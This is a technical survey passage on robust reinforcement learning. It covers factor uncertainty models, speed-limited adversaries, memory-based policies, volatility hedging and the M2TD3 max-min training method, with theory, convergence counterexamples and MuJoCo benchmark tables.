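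Both results concern the hardest instances, in which constraints link many probabilities. A simulator with two or three uncertain constants can be much easier to handle. To evaluate their finished policies, Zouitine and colleagues divided the range of each of three parameters into ten and ran five episodes at each of the 1,000 grid points, which is feasible on one computer. With ten parameters, the grid would have ten billion points, and training requires finding the worst case again every time the policy changes.

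A designer can enlarge Ω until it is rectangular and solve the easier problem exactly, but this risks choosing Route B. The designer can also keep Ω as it is and search for a bad ω, as the gradient method M2TD3 of Tanabe and colleagues does, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. Two other approaches change the model itself.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that a few unknown factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor w_i is a probability distribution over next states, and the distribution for state s and action a is a weighted average of the factors:

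P(s, a, s′) = Σ u_i(s, a) w_i(s′)

The weights u_i(s, a) are known, non-negative and add up to 1, and the adversary chooses the factors. In a medical model, genetic or demographic factors may influence how patients in several health states respond to treatment, so an error in one factor changes the transitions from all those states together.

Any uncertainty set can take this form, with one factor for each state-action pair, so the form alone does not make the problem easier. The extra assumption is that the adversary chooses each factor independently of the others, from a set of its own. Each round of the algorithm then has two steps:

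1. For every factor, find the w_i in its set that minimises Σ w_i(s′) v(s′), and call the minimum β_i.
2. For every state, set v(s) to the largest value of r(s, a) + γ Σ u_i(s, a) β_i over the actions.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The best policy never has to randomise.

The shared factors cause no difficulty because, as the first step shows, the most damaging w_i is the same for every state that uses it. It puts as much weight as it can on next states with low values. Sharing therefore does not weaken the adversary, which would choose the same w_i everywhere even if it could choose a different one in each state. A factor model is less conservative than a rectangular one only if it allows a smaller set of distributions for each state and action.

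In the first experiment, an operator can repair a ten-state machine or leave it alone. The ordinary optimal policy has a nominal return scaled to 100. When each probability may be wrong by up to 0.09, that policy's worst-case return is 90.04 over the factor set and 85.46 over an s-rectangular set. However, the two sets have different budgets. The s-rectangular adversary has a total budget for both actions in a state and can use all of it on the action the policy takes. That total is √2 (about 1.41) times the budget for one factor. The loss over the s-rectangular set is 1.46 times the loss over the factor set, so the larger budget probably accounts for most of the difference.

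In the second experiment, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with six possible health states, one of which is death. The table gives the results for the same maximum error of 0.09. The last column is the average return when the errors are random and independent.

| Policy trained on | Nominal return | Worst case over its own set | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor set | 92.92 | 36.56 | 73.77 |
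| s-rectangular set | 89.56 | 38.69 | 64.94 |

The ordinary policy scores 100 on the nominal model, 35.63 in the worst case over the factor set, and 31.51 in the worst case over the s-rectangular set. Compared with it, the factor policy's nominal return is 7.1 points lower and its worst case is 0.9 points higher, while the s-rectangular policy's nominal return is 10.4 points lower and its worst case is 7.2 points higher. The factor policy does better under random errors, but it adds very little worst-case protection here.

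Factor models suit tables of estimated probabilities better than they suit physics simulators, because a parameter such as a robot's mass does not enter the transition probabilities as a weighted average of a few distributions.

### Limiting the change per step

Zouitine and colleagues keep the physical parameter and restrict its speed. In their time-constrained robust Markov decision process, the adversary may move ω by at most L at each step:

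‖ω_{t+1} − ω_t‖ ≤ L

Examples include a worn rod that slowly stretches and traffic in a busy town. In the route example, any limit that stops the wind from reversing within one step restores Route A's guarantee of 1.

The adversary's options now depend on the previous value of ω, so the method treats ω as part of the state:

v(s, ω) = max over a of min over ‖b‖ ≤ L of Σ P_{ω+b}(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′, ω + b) ]

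The right-hand side is again a contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges, even without assuming rectangularity. This is consistent with the hardness result because the policy that solves the equation can depend on ω, while the original problem was to find one policy that works when ω is unknown. With L = 0, the equation gives the best policy for each known ω.

There are three variants, which differ in what the policy observes. Oracle-TC receives the state and the true ω. Stacked-TC receives the current state together with the previous state and action, from which a network may be able to infer ω approximately. Vanilla TC receives only the current state. The convergence proof covers only the oracle. For the other two, the paper proves that the worst-case return changes by at most L′t over t steps, where

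L′ = γ L_P / (1 − γ)² + L_r / (1 − γ)

L_P and L_r bound how much the transition probabilities and the rewards can change in one step. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies L_P by 9,900, but returns cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless L_P is below about 0.01. In a deterministic simulator, any change of ω that alters the next state gives L_P = 2.

The experiments use five walking and standing tasks from the MuJoCo simulator, each with three uncertain parameters. For the one-legged Hopper, these are floor friction and the masses of the torso and thigh. The team scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and trained with the limit L = 0.001, so the adversary can cross the full range of one parameter over a 1,000-step episode. They added this limit to two existing methods, M2TD3 and RARL, which trains a second network as the adversary. To test a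 policy, they froze it and trained a new slow-moving adversary against it for five million steps.

Scores are normalised so that ordinary training on the nominal model gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. Averaged over the five tasks, M2TD3 with the time limit scored 3.07 in the oracle variant, 2.10 in the stacked and 2.90 in the vanilla. Domain randomisation scored 1.47. The time limit raised RARL's score from −0.08 to 1.46 in the vanilla variant.

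The stacked policy did worse than the vanilla one, even though it sees more, because of a single task, HumanoidStandup. On the other four tasks, the stacked variant averages 2.98 and the vanilla 2.62. HumanoidStandup also distorts the scale, because M2TD3's raw score there is slightly below that of ordinary training. The raw returns are easier to interpret. In the table, "TC" is the vanilla variant of M2TD3 with the time limit, and "DR" is domain randomisation.

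| Task | Slow drift: TC | Slow drift: M2TD3 | Slow drift: DR | Worst fixed setting: TC | Worst fixed setting: M2TD3 | Worst fixed setting: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7,181 | 5,622 | 7,247 | −271 | 2,323 | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,516 | 3,671 | 4,986 | 3,287 | 2,032 | 2,211 |
| Hopper | 2,511 | 1,120 | 1,642 | 333 | 274 | 245 |
| HumanoidStandup | 129,183 | 102,839 | 109,618 | 73,428 | 71,901 | 64,887 |
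| Walker | 4,964 | 4,078 | 4,380 | 2,604 | 2,214 | 1,318 |

Under slow drift, the time-constrained policy beats M2TD3 on all five tasks and domain randomisation on four. On the worst fixed setting, it performs very poorly on Ant but beats M2TD3 on the other four tasks, though only the lead on HalfCheetah is large compared with the variation between training runs. The two methods' normalised averages are nearly equal, at 1.02 and 1.00.

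The slow-drift test can also be milder than a test at the worst fixed setting. An adversary that can change the parameters slowly can also keep them fixed, so if it could start from the worst setting, the return under drift could not exceed the return at that setting. On Ant, the time-constrained policy got 7,181 under drift and −271 at the worst fixed setting. The drifting adversary evidently started somewhere less harmful and had no time to reach the worst region. The results are good evidence that limiting the adversary's speed recovers performance in ordinary conditions, but weak evidence that it improves protection against a bad constant parameter.

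### Why memory helps when the parameter is fixed

If ω never changes, every transition carries information about it. For example, a robot that accelerates less than expected under a known torque is probably heavier than the nominal model. A policy with memory can use the first steps to estimate ω and then act on that estimate, while a memoryless policy has to use the same compromise throughout. Adaptive controllers on real robots rely on this kind of estimation.

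In another invented example, an agent has to lean against the wind at each of 100 steps. It earns 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and it learns the wind's direction only after leaning. The table shows the expected returns of three policies. The first tosses a coin at every step. The other two toss a coin only at the first step. After that, the second always leans against the first wind it observed, and the third leans against the most recent wind.

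| Policy | Wind never changes | Wind reverses once, halfway | Worst sequence of winds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First observed wind | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Most recent wind | 99.5 | 98.5 | 0.5 |

No memoryless policy can guarantee more than 50 against a constant wind, but a policy with memory can guarantee nearly twice that. If the wind can change at every step, flipping a coin is the best policy, and optimizing against a time-varying model produces that policy.

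Memory can also help when it does not raise the worst case. In the friction example at the start, policy B had the best worst case, 60, but scored only 70 at medium friction, where A scored 100. A policy with memory could estimate the friction level after a few steps, then act like B on a slippery floor and like A elsewhere. Its worst case would stay near 60, and it would recover most of the 30 points that B loses at medium friction.

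The best policy is hard to compute because the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed. Discounting helps a little. Grand-Clément notes that a policy can stop using its memory after some number of steps and still be almost optimal, because later rewards count for little. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward ranges from 0 to 100, and 459 steps are enough to come within 1 point of the best guarantee. Wang and colleagues construct a policy for the case where the adversary must stay constant but the robust Bellman equation fails. The policy uses model-based reinforcement learning to explore first and later exploit what it has learned, and it approaches the optimum as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) grows.

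### When the parameter shifts after all

The second policy in the wind example does worse than a coin flip if the wind reverses halfway. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in trained networks. In the paper's problem, a bank has sold a contract whose payoff depends on a share price, and it trades the share to offset the risk. The right trades depend on the share's volatility, which nobody observes directly.

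A common way to prepare for unknown volatility is domain randomisation with a fixed parameter, which draws the volatility at random for each simulated price path and keeps it constant along the path. On average, uncertainty about a constant parameter can only fall as observations accumulate, and it falls to zero if different values produce different price behaviour. A network with memory therefore learns to adapt its trades more and more closely to its estimate of the volatility, and the training data contain no examples where that is a mistake.

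The paper's remedy is to keep the average uncertainty steady over time, a condition it calls stationary ambiguity. In its experiments, the simulator redraws the volatility each day with probability 0.01, so the volatility stays fixed throughout about half of the 64-day trading paths. The paper acknowledges that the condition is not sufficient by itself, because a simulator with no uncertainty also satisfies it.

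Mueller and colleagues trained one network on constant volatility and one on volatility that was occasionally redrawn, using the same distribution of volatilities for both. Each network watched prices for 64 days and then traded for 64 days. The price paths for the first two rows of the table came from the two training simulators. For the last two rows, the team set one volatility for the watching period and one for the trading period. These rows show the pairs at which the gap between the networks was largest in either direction. The risk score in the table gives extra weight to large losses, and lower is better.

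| Test | Trained on constant volatility | Trained with redraws |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with constant volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Simulator with redraws | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Case most favourable to redraws | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case most favourable to constant volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

The two networks perform almost identically on average, even in the simulator with redraws, because large shifts are rare there. The difference appears only when the test sets the two volatilities directly. At the largest gap, the network trained with redraws has 9% less risk. It performs worse than the other network mainly when volatility stays low throughout.

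The team also trained a small separate network to read each trading network's volatility estimate from its internal state. When volatility jumped from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate in the network trained on constant volatility moved slowly and its error band stayed narrow, while the estimate in the other network moved quickly and its band widened.

When the redraw probability is high, simulated prices no longer resemble those of a share with steady volatility, and the network does worse whether or not a shift occurs. Redrawing every day is the randomised counterpart of the time-varying model and has a similar drawback.

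To test the methods on real prices, the team fitted the distribution of volatilities to S&P 100 shares from 2006 to 2015 and traded ten kinds of contract on data from 2016 to 2025. On four kinds, all the methods performed similarly, though training on constant volatility did slightly better. On the other six, training with redraws gave the lowest risk, often by a substantial margin. In the 10% of periods with the largest volatility changes, the network trained on constant volatility did worse than a simple textbook formula on five of the ten contracts. The team did not retrain either network during the ten years, and they say that frequent retraining might reduce the difference between them.

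None of this training was max-min, so the results concern the danger of relying on a parameter to stay constant and do not test worst-case methods. Hedging also differs from robotics because the model assumes that the bank's trades don't affect prices, so the network receives the same evidence whatever it does. A robot learns about its mass and friction through its own movements, so a cautious policy may take longer to detect that they have changed.

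## Max-min policy training by simultaneous gradient ascent and descent

A designer who keeps a non-rectangular Ω has to look for its worst member while the policy is still changing. One obvious scheme is to train the policy fully against the current ω, find the ω that is worst for the new policy, and repeat. This can fail even when the policy and ω are each a single number and the problem has one well-behaved solution.

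### A two-variable example

Tanabe and colleagues show the failure with the function

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

Let x be the policy, chosen to maximise f, and y the uncertainty parameter, chosen to minimise it. The function f has a single maximum in x for each fixed y, and a single minimum in y for each fixed x. The solution is x = y = 0, a saddle point, meaning that changing x alone cannot increase f and changing y alone cannot decrease it.

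The best x for a given y is (α/2)y, and the best y for a given x is −(α/2)x. With α = 4, each best response therefore has twice the magnitude of the other variable. Starting from x = 1, y goes to −2, x to −4, y to 8 and x to 16, so every round multiplies x by −4. For positive α, alternating best responses converge only if α is below 2.

Simultaneous gradient ascent-descent moves both sides at once, each by a small step along its own slope:

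x ← x + η(−2x + αy)

y ← y − η(2y + αx)

With α = 4 and a step size η of 0.1, the new point is (0.8x + 0.4y, 0.8y − 0.4x). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 0.8, and so multiplies the distance by about 0.89. In the table, the turn-taking scheme starts from x = 1 and the simultaneous steps start from x = 1, y = 0.

| Round | x when taking turns | Distance from the solution, simultaneous steps |
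|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −64 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.33 |

Simultaneous updates converge only if the steps are small. For α = 4, the step size η must be below 0.2, and at η = 0.3 the distance to the saddle point grows by 26% per step. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that stopping each best response early would also reduce the problem with taking turns.

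Without the two squared terms, the function is αxy. The solution is still x = y = 0, but simultaneous steps now move away from it. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + α²η², which exceeds 1 for every step size. With α = 4 and η = 0.1, the distance grows by 7.7% per step and reaches about 1,700 times its initial value after 100 steps. The distance grows because each step (ηαy, −ηαx) is perpendicular to the line from the solution to the current point, so it follows a tangent to the circle through that point and ends outside the circle. If the update to y instead uses the new x, small steps circle the solution without approaching it.

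In the first function, the squared terms pull each variable back towards zero, and the steps converge when this pull is stronger than the rotation. Simultaneous steps are therefore not guaranteed to converge in general. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which effect will be stronger.

### Guarantees for robust policy gradients

More is known when the policy is a table of action probabilities and the method computes gradients exactly. Even in an ordinary Markov decision process, the expected return is not a concave function of that table. Gradient ascent still does not stall at a poor policy there, provided every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. This is due to a property called gradient dominance, which means that the gap between a policy's return and the best return is at most a constant times a measure of the remaining slope. That measure is therefore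 zero only at the best policies.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, tried to extend policy gradient to the robust problem using two nested loops. The inner loop searches for a transition model that is within a tolerance of the worst one for the current policy. The outer loop then takes one gradient step on the policy under that model, and the tolerance shrinks from round to round. They preferred this to alternating single steps on the policy and the model, which they describe as fast but prone to oscillation. The usual remedy for the oscillation is to use different step sizes for the policy and the model.

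The inner loop is guaranteed to converge when Ω is convex and rectangular. For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so gradient dominance holds for the adversary too. Gradient steps on the transition probabilities come within ε of the worst case after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². However, the constant is so large that for ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99, costs between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, the theorem requires at least 6 × 10¹⁶ steps. The method did far better in practice. On randomly generated problems of three sizes, with 50 instances each, its error relative to robust value iteration fell towards zero.

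For the outer loop, the paper claimed that, for any closed and bounded Ω, the policy comes within ε of the best worst case after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that this claim and a similar one in an earlier paper by Kitamura are false. The 2022 proof uses a quantity that is never positive as an upper bound on a gap that is never negative.

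The counterexample uses only two transition models. There are two ordinary states, 1 and 2, and a third in which the agent receives a penalty of 1. In the first model, action A leads from either ordinary state to state 1, while action B leads from state 1 to the penalty state and from state 2 back to itself. In the second model, states 1 and 2 swap roles. An agent that always takes A is penalized only if it starts in the penalty state, so its expected penalty is 0.1 in both models. An agent that always takes B is also penalized if it starts in state 1 in the first model or state 2 in the second, and its expected penalty is 0.505.

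Always taking B is nevertheless a local optimum. Suppose the agent occasionally takes A in state 1. Under the first model this helps a little, because it delays the cost. Under the second model, state 1 is safe, and A moves the agent to state 2, where B leads to the costly state. The adversary picks the second model, so the worst-case cost rises. Occasionally taking A in state 2 fails in the same way under the first model, and doing so in both states raises the cost under both models. Gradient descent that starts from "always B" therefore stays close to it.

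The paper also proves that no other efficient method can work in general unless P = NP. With a finite list of transition models, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within ε of the best, for any ε below 0.5γ³/(1 − γ). If γ = 0.99 and each step costs between 0 and 1, this limit is about 48.5 on a total cost between 0 and 100, so even a very rough approximation is hard. An engineer who chooses ten friction values to train on has such a list and can easily find the worst value for a given policy, but this does not make the best policy easy to find.

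The claimed rate does hold under extra conditions, again provided that every state can be the starting state:

| Uncertainty set | Does exact policy gradient find a near-optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and action | Yes |
| Factor model with independent factors | Yes |
| Any set in which every policy has a single worst transition model | Yes |
| Rectangular by state only | Unknown; Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does |
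| Finite list of models | Not in general |

The constants are huge here too, since the bound on the number of updates contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ for γ = 0.99. The third row suggests a possible remedy for convex sets that are not rectangular, which is to penalize the adversary's distance from the nominal model. If the penalty is strong enough, every policy has a single worst model. But a strong penalty also keeps the adversary close to the nominal model, which reduces the protection.

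The unknown case in the table affects later convergence proofs. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) drops the inner loop and interleaves single steps on the policy and the model. To keep these steps stable, it uses quadratic terms to tie the policy and the model to slowly moving reference points. These terms have the same effect as −x² and y² in the two-variable example. The method converged faster than the double loop in the paper's experiments. Its convergence proof covers sets that are rectangular by state, but it uses the dominance property from Wang, Ho and Petrik, so it now depends on the conjecture. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) claimed global convergence for softmax policies, a more practical way to represent action probabilities. Kitamura and colleagues list it among the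 works that assumed the same property.

### Hardness with neural networks

When the policy is a neural network, the return is neither concave in the policy's weights nor convex in ω, so one might settle for a local solution. At such a point, to first order, no small change to the weights alone raises the return and no small change to ω alone lowers it. Simultaneous gradient ascent-descent stops at exactly these points.

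Finding even one of them can be intractable. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems, such as computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but no known efficient general algorithm. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had proved hardness in 2021, but only when one side's choice restricts the other's. The 2026 result covers the case where the choices don't restrict each other, as in simulator training, where Ω does not depend on the policy.

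Ordinary gradient descent with sufficiently small steps cannot cycle, because each step lowers the function and its value therefore measures progress. In ascent-descent, one side raises the function while the other lowers it. Bernasconi and Castiglioni show that the problem has no such measure of progress in general, which fits the cycling that practitioners often see. Known convergence results for functions of this kind either assume a start close to a solution or require additional structure.

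The instances in this proof have many variables on both sides. As with the earlier hardness results, a problem with only a few uncertain simulator constants may be much easier, and only experiments can show whether a practical method works well on such problems.

### M2TD3: the problem and the critic

M2TD3 (Tanabe et al., NeurIPS 2022) applies simultaneous ascent-descent to neural-network policies. It extends TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic method for continuous control. TD3 trains a policy μ_θ with weights θ that gives one action for each state. It learns from a replay buffer of stored transitions. It also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate.

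The method rests on four assumptions:

1. A simulator is available.
2. The uncertainty takes the form of a parameter ω in a set Ω, and the designer can set ω in the simulator.
3. The real system matches the simulator at some ω* in Ω, which stays fixed during an episode.
4. The value of ω* is unknown, is not unique, or changes from one episode to the next.

The third assumption is that the parameters stay fixed during an episode and that the real system lies in Ω. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate fixed parameters with the factory whose robot arms all differ slightly, and with a single arm that ages so slowly that its dynamics hardly change within an episode.

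The critic in M2TD3, with weights φ, takes ω as a third input besides the state and the action, and learns to satisfy

Q(s, a, ω) = r_ω(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, μ_θ(s′), ω) ]

The same ω appears on both sides, so Q is the return in a simulator whose parameter never changes. M3DDPG, one of the baselines, instead puts the worst ω on the right-hand side, so it assumes an adversary that changes ω over time.

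Because the critic is a neural network that takes ω as an extra input, the method can easily compute the gradient of Q with respect to ω, whereas simulators are often hard to differentiate. This gradient shows which changes in friction or mass would reduce the return. The critic can also learn from transitions at every setting, because each stored transition includes the ω that the simulator used to produce it.

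The training problem has three levels. In the formula, ω̂ is the current guess at the worst parameter:

max over θ of min over ω̂ of J(θ, ω̂; φ*), where φ* minimises L(φ; θ)

L is the mean squared difference between the two sides of the critic's equation. J is the average of Q(s, μ_θ(s), ω̂) over the states in the replay buffer. J differs slightly from the expected return at ω̂ because the stored states come from episodes at many values of ω. For example, if ω̂ describes a slippery floor, the average includes postures that the robot reached on a rough one. J equals the expected return at ω̂ only if all the training episodes run at ω̂.

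### The update equations

At every step of the simulator, M2TD3 draws M = 100 stored transitions at random and updates the critic:

y_i = r_i + γ Q_φ(s′_i, μ_θ(s′_i), ω_i)

φ ← φ − λ ∇_φ (1/M) Σ ( y_i − Q_φ(s_i, a_i, ω_i) )²

At every second step it also updates the policy and the worst-case guess:

J̃(θ, ω̂) = (1/M) Σ Q_φ(s_i, μ_θ(s_i), ω̂)

θ ← θ + λ ∇_θ J̃(θ, ω̂)

ω̂ ← ω̂ − λ ∇_ω̂ J̃(θ, ω̂)

The critic's update uses ω_i, the value the simulator ran with, while the other two updates use ω̂. M2TD3 also adds noise to ω in the target y_i so that the critic's estimate varies smoothly with ω.

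The last two lines have the same form as the steps on f(x, y). The learning rate λ is 0.0003 in all three updates, so the method does not use different step sizes to prevent oscillation. The implementation replaces these plain steps with Adam, which adapts the size of each step. Tanabe and colleagues give no convergence proof and rely on several stabilising techniques.

### Several candidates for the worst parameter

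A single ω̂ can get stuck at a value that is not the worst case for the current policy. In an invented example, the return is 4 − (θ − ω)², with θ and ω between −1 and 1. The best policy is θ = 0, with a worst-case return of 3 at ω = −1 and ω = 1. Training starts with θ = 0 and ω̂ = 0.5. Descent moves ω̂ away from θ until it stops at 1, and ascent moves θ towards ω̂ until it reaches 1. There, J̃ is 4, but the true worst-case return, at ω = −1, is 0, which is the lowest of any policy.

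The solution in this example is not a saddle point, because with ω fixed at 1, the policy could improve by moving away from θ = 0. Simultaneous steps with a single ω̂ therefore cannot converge to it. If a second candidate starts at −0.5, any move of θ to the right makes the left-hand candidate the worse case for the policy, which moves θ back and keeps it near 0.

M2TD3 therefore keeps N candidates, normally five. At each policy update, it computes J̃ for all of them and selects the candidate with the lowest value. It then updates the policy against that candidate, which is the only one it changes in that step.

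Extra candidates are useless if they all sit in the same place or if some of them are never the worst. Two refresh rules deal with this. M2TD3 replaces a candidate with a random point of Ω if

- it comes within a distance of 0.1 of another candidate, or
- p_k, a running estimate of how often candidate k is the worst, falls to 0.05 or less.

After each policy update, p_k moves a fraction 1/T of the way towards 1 for the worst candidate and towards 0 for the others, where T is the number of steps in the last episode. A refreshed candidate starts with p_k at 1/N, or 0.2 with five candidates. If it is never the worst, its p_k falls to 0.05 after about 1,400 policy updates when episodes last 1,000 steps, but after only about 140 when they last 100. A short episode usually means that the robot fell, so the sampled ω was probably harmful. Updating p_k faster after short episodes makes training focus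 on the harmful candidate and replace the others sooner. In preliminary experiments, the 1/T rate worked better than a constant one.

### The sampler and the soft variant

The method also needs a rule for choosing ω in each training episode. The critic needs experience from across Ω to locate the worst parameter, but J matches the true objective only if the episodes use values of ω close to ω̂.

M2TD3 moves gradually from the first requirement to the second. It draws ω uniformly from Ω for the first 100,000 steps, then picks candidate k with probability p_k and adds Gaussian noise. The noise setting starts at half the length of each parameter's range and falls to a twentieth by the middle of training.

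The soft variant, SoftM2TD3, changes only the policy's objective. Instead of the lowest J̃ it maximises a weighted average over all the candidates:

Σ p_k J̃(θ, ω̂_k)

Early in training the weights are equal, and the objective resembles that of domain randomisation. If one candidate is nearly always the worst, its weight approaches 1 and the objective becomes that of M2TD3. An error in locating the worst parameter does less harm in this version because the policy never trains against only one candidate.

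### Nineteen simulated tasks

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo environments, each with one to three uncertain parameters. The ranges are wide, with the torso mass in Ant 1 running from 0.1 to 3.0 (default 0.33) and the pole mass in InvertedPendulum 1 from 1 to 31 (default 4.9). Small HalfCheetah 1 and Small Hopper 1 repeat other tasks with a narrower range of friction. In Hopper 2 and Hopper 3, the default torso mass lies outside Ω.

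Each method had ten training runs on each task, lasting two, four or five million steps depending on the number of parameters. Each policy's test consisted of 30 episodes at every point of a grid with ten equally spaced values per parameter. The worst-case score is the lowest of the grid-point means, and the average score is their mean. Domain randomisation also used TD3, with ω drawn uniformly from Ω.

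The table gives the 2022 results. The number after each task's name is the number of uncertain parameters, "DR" means domain randomisation, and "nominal" refers to ordinary TD3 trained at the default setting.

| Task | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: soft variant | Worst: DR | Worst: nominal | Average: M2TD3 | Average: DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 1 | 3,840 | 4,080 | 3,510 | 2,220 | 4,510 | 5,250 |
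| Ant 2 | 4,130 | 3,920 | 1,640 | 1,590 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
| Ant 3 | 100 | 70 | −320 | −99 | 2,660 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | 3,240 | 3,190 | −340 | 3,890 | 5,930 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2,610 | 2,820 | 2,120 | −530 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 930 | 1,530 | 1,090 | −610 | 3,790 | 5,540 |
| Hopper 1 | 621 | 598 | 528 | 400 | 2,680 | 2,570 |
| Hopper 2 | 533 | 579 | 468 | 210 | 2,510 | 1,890 |
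| Hopper 3 | 284 | 198 | 210 | 140 | 850 | 1,500 |
| HumanoidStandup 1 | 93,300 | 94,900 | 96,800 | 85,000 | 108,000 | 112,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 2 | 65,000 | 79,400 | 73,100 | 73,000 | 97,000 | 106,000 |
| HumanoidStandup 3 | 62,000 | 59,900 | 54,100 | 57,000 | 109,000 | 104,000 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 822 | 653 | 318 | 24 | 966 | 932 |
| InvertedPendulum 2 | 356 | 136 | 57 | 3 | 613 | 918 |
| Walker 1 | 2,830 | 3,020 | 2,190 | 680 | 3,700 | 3,590 |
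| Walker 2 | 3,140 | 2,640 | 2,310 | 280 | 4,720 | 4,540 |
| Walker 3 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 1,320 | 170 | 4,270 | 4,480 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | 5,070 | 6,760 | 30 | 6,000 | 8,110 |
| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | 2,230 | 3,420 | 2,840 | 2,960 | 3,440 |

M2TD3 has a higher worst case than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks and a higher average on six. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. The worst-case scores differ by more than two standard errors on only eight tasks. M2TD3 leads on seven of these (all three Ant tasks, HalfCheetah 2, Hopper 2 and both pendulums) and domain randomisation on one, Small HalfCheetah 1. The benefit is clearest on the pendulum. The policy trained at the default pole mass scores a perfect 1,000 at that mass but only 24 at its worst mass, while M2TD3 scores 822 at its worst.

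Worst-case training with M2TD3 reduced average performance most on Hopper 3, where its average was 43% below that of domain randomisation. The average was 25% to 34% lower on the HalfCheetah tasks and no lower on Hopper 1, Walker 1 and Walker 2.

The soft variant has better worst-case performance than domain randomisation on 15 of the 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3. It was also meant to improve average performance, but its average is higher than M2TD3's on only nine tasks.

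The underlying algorithm also matters. Tanabe and colleagues tested a version of their method, M2-DDPG, that uses TD3's predecessor, DDPG. Its worst-case performance was lower than M2TD3's on 18 of the 19 tasks and lower than that of domain randomisation with TD3 on 12. The two baselines with learned adversaries, RARL and M3DDPG, also used DDPG, so M2-DDPG is the fairer comparison for them. Its worst-case performance was better than RARL's on all 19 tasks and better than M3DDPG's on 17.

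### Where domain randomisation had the better worst case

Domain randomisation has a higher worst case than M2TD3 over the same Ω on six tasks: HalfCheetah 1 and 3, HumanoidStandup 1 and 2, and the two tasks with a small Ω. Its worst-case score is 3,420 against M2TD3's 2,880 on Small Hopper 1, and 6,760 against 5,270 on Small HalfCheetah 1. On both of these tasks, its worst case is even higher than M2TD3's average. The network could therefore represent a policy with a much better worst case than the one M2TD3 found, so max-min training did not find the best solution.

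Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of max-min optimisation. In their view, when Ω is small and a policy's return varies little across it, a high average return nearly guarantees a high worst-case return. Domain randomisation then does almost as well in the worst case by maximising the average, which is easier, while M2TD3 stops at a suboptimal policy.

This explanation fits Small Hopper 1 well. Ordinary TD3 trained at the default friction already has a worst case of 2,840, so Ω contains almost no frictions that require robust training. The explanation fits Small HalfCheetah 1 less well. The ordinary policy there averages 3,730 but has a worst case of 30, so some frictions in the set do make it fail, yet domain randomisation still did better than M2TD3. This advantage disappears when Ω grows. Raising the upper limit on friction from 3 to 4 in HalfCheetah cuts the worst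 case of domain randomisation from 6,760 to 3,190, about the same as M2TD3's 3,140. In Hopper, raising it from 2 to 3 puts M2TD3 ahead, with 621 against 528 for domain randomisation.

### Which components help

Tanabe and colleagues tested the components separately on InvertedPendulum 1, again with ten training runs per variant.

| Variant | Worst case | Standard error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
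| 1 candidate | 577 | 129 | 810 |
| 5 candidates (standard) | 822 | 113 | 966 |
| 10 candidates | 907 | 89 | 989 |
| 5 candidates, no distance rule | 907 | 88 | 908 |
| 5 candidates, no frequency rule | 541 | 145 | 690 |

More candidates gave better scores, and dropping the frequency rule lowered them about as much as using a single candidate. The distance rule made no clear difference, though the paper suggests it might help more with a distance suited to each task. However, the gap between one and five candidates is only about 1.4 standard errors, and the test covers one task with one uncertain parameter.

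HalfCheetah 1 also provides some direct evidence that the candidates follow the worst parameter as it moves. The friction at which the policy did worst kept switching between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The candidates M2TD3 trained against were near 0.1 and 4.0 early on and near 0.5 midway through. A single ω̂ moving by small steps would have had to cross most of the range to follow a switch between 0.5 and 4.0.

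### An adversary that pushes the robot

In another experiment, the adversary applies a force to the robot instead of setting a parameter. A network chooses the force at every step from the current state, and the same ascent-descent updates train this network alongside the policy. This experiment uses one adversary instead of a set of candidates. To measure the worst case, Tanabe and colleagues froze each policy, trained new adversaries against it in three runs of two million steps each, and kept the lowest score they recorded.

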